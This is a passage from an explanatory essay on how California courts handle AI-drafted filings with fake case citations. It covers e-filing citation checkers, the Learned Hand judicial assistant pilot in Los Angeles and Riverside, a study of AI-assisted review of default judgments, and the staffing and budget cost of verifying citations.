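In California, the best place for a checker may be the electronic filing system. Before the café owner submits her brief, the system could warn her that it couldn't find three of her cases. She could then fix them before the contractor's lawyer saw them, without using any court staff time. The warning would need careful wording, or she might delete a valid case. A clerk can't reject her brief because software flags a citation, and shouldn't be able to, given the false alarms. A court that had banned generative AI under Rule 10.430 could still offer a simple database lookup, which doesn't need a language model.

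### AI assistants for judges

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting a more ambitious tool, from the startup Learned Hand, in February 2026, and Riverside County is also testing it. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and helps write research memos, draft orders and tentative rulings, according to a CalMatters article that the HSJ Chronicle republished. Santa Clara and San Francisco are not part of the test.

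The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000, according to the blog Abusive Discretion (2026), while Riverside's is worth $10,000. If an hour of a research attorney's time costs the court $100, the Los Angeles pilot would have to save 3,140 hours, or about a year and a half of one attorney's work, to pay for itself. That doesn't seem very hard for a court with 585 judicial positions, if the tool works and enough judges use it. But only a select group has access so far.

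Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026) reports that the tool links its output to the source material in the case file. The links make it easy to check a statement such as "the contractor admits that he left the job in March". They protect less against false statements about the law, because a fake case cited in the contractor's brief is also part of the case file. After *Campos*, a judge who relies on a fake case in a ruling abuses their discretion, whether the case came from a lawyer or from the court's own software.

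The courts are using the tool mainly in civil and probate matters, but contracts and emails show that they have also discussed or authorized tests in criminal and family cases. Some judges, prosecutors and public defenders are worried about accuracy, bias and transparency. Transparency seems the easiest to fix. The problem, in the words of a Route Fifty headline, is that "you won't know if it's looking at your case", and a sentence in the tentative ruling disclosing the tool's use would solve it. A litigant could then at least ask the judge at the hearing to look again at something the tool might have missed.

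Better evidence supports a narrower kind of AI assistant, one that points reviewers to the relevant passages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the judgment should have been smaller. They then tested an assistant of this kind. It reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on the legal requirements that took the most searching through documents.

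Those are the best results, not the average, but they suggest that AI can save staff time in debt cases, which are numerous and repetitive, and free some of it for contested motions. The audit also shows that courts were making many mistakes with papers people had prepared without AI.

Courts that want to try AI currently have few good options. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure, judiciary-run system where judges could test the leading models. For California, one statewide test would make more sense than 58 separate ones, because most of the smaller courts have only two or three judges and nobody to evaluate software.

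### More staff, and the missing budget

*Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* (Slomanson, May 2026) argues that emerging rules promote accuracy but push judges and arbitrators to verify citations more aggressively, which could strain already limited resources.

"Ordered" is a little strong, because no California rule requires a judge to look up every citation. Section 128.7 and SB 574 put the duty to check on the people who file. But *Campos* comes close to requiring it in practice, because a judge who doesn't look may end up relying on a case that doesn't exist. The complaint is also right about the incentives, since a chatbot saves the lawyer time but leaves the court and the other side to find its mistakes.

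Hiring people would be the most reliable remedy and the most expensive. Suppose a county has 20 civil judges like the one in the example, and AI adds 20 hours of checking a week for each. That is 400 hours a week, or the work of ten full-time research attorneys. At $200,000 each, including benefits, they would cost $2 million a year. If the court used a checker as good as Claude Code and only looked into its warnings, the checking for all 20 judges would take about 40 hours a week, or one attorney. It would therefore be sensible to try the software first and then hire people for the remaining work.

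Courts are less likely to get new judges. The number of judicial positions statewide grew from 1,983 in 2021–22 to 2,013 in 2024–25, slightly more than the 1,968 the Judicial Council estimated were needed, though some courts had far too few. San Francisco and Santa Clara have few filings per position, so they would have trouble arguing that they should get new judges first.

The formula could also be slow to reflect any extra work from AI-drafted filings. It multiplies the number of cases of each type by the average time a case of that type takes. If the café owner's kind of lawsuit began to take 20% longer because of citation checks and extra motions, but the number of lawsuits stayed the same, the estimated need wouldn't change until the council measured the times again. The council's latest averages come from a 2024 study, and AI drafting seems to have become much more common in Santa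 Clara since then.

Fines won't pay for the ten attorneys. That would take 200 fines a year as large as the one in *Noland*, and CalMatters counted only 19 people fined in roughly the first year after *Noland*.
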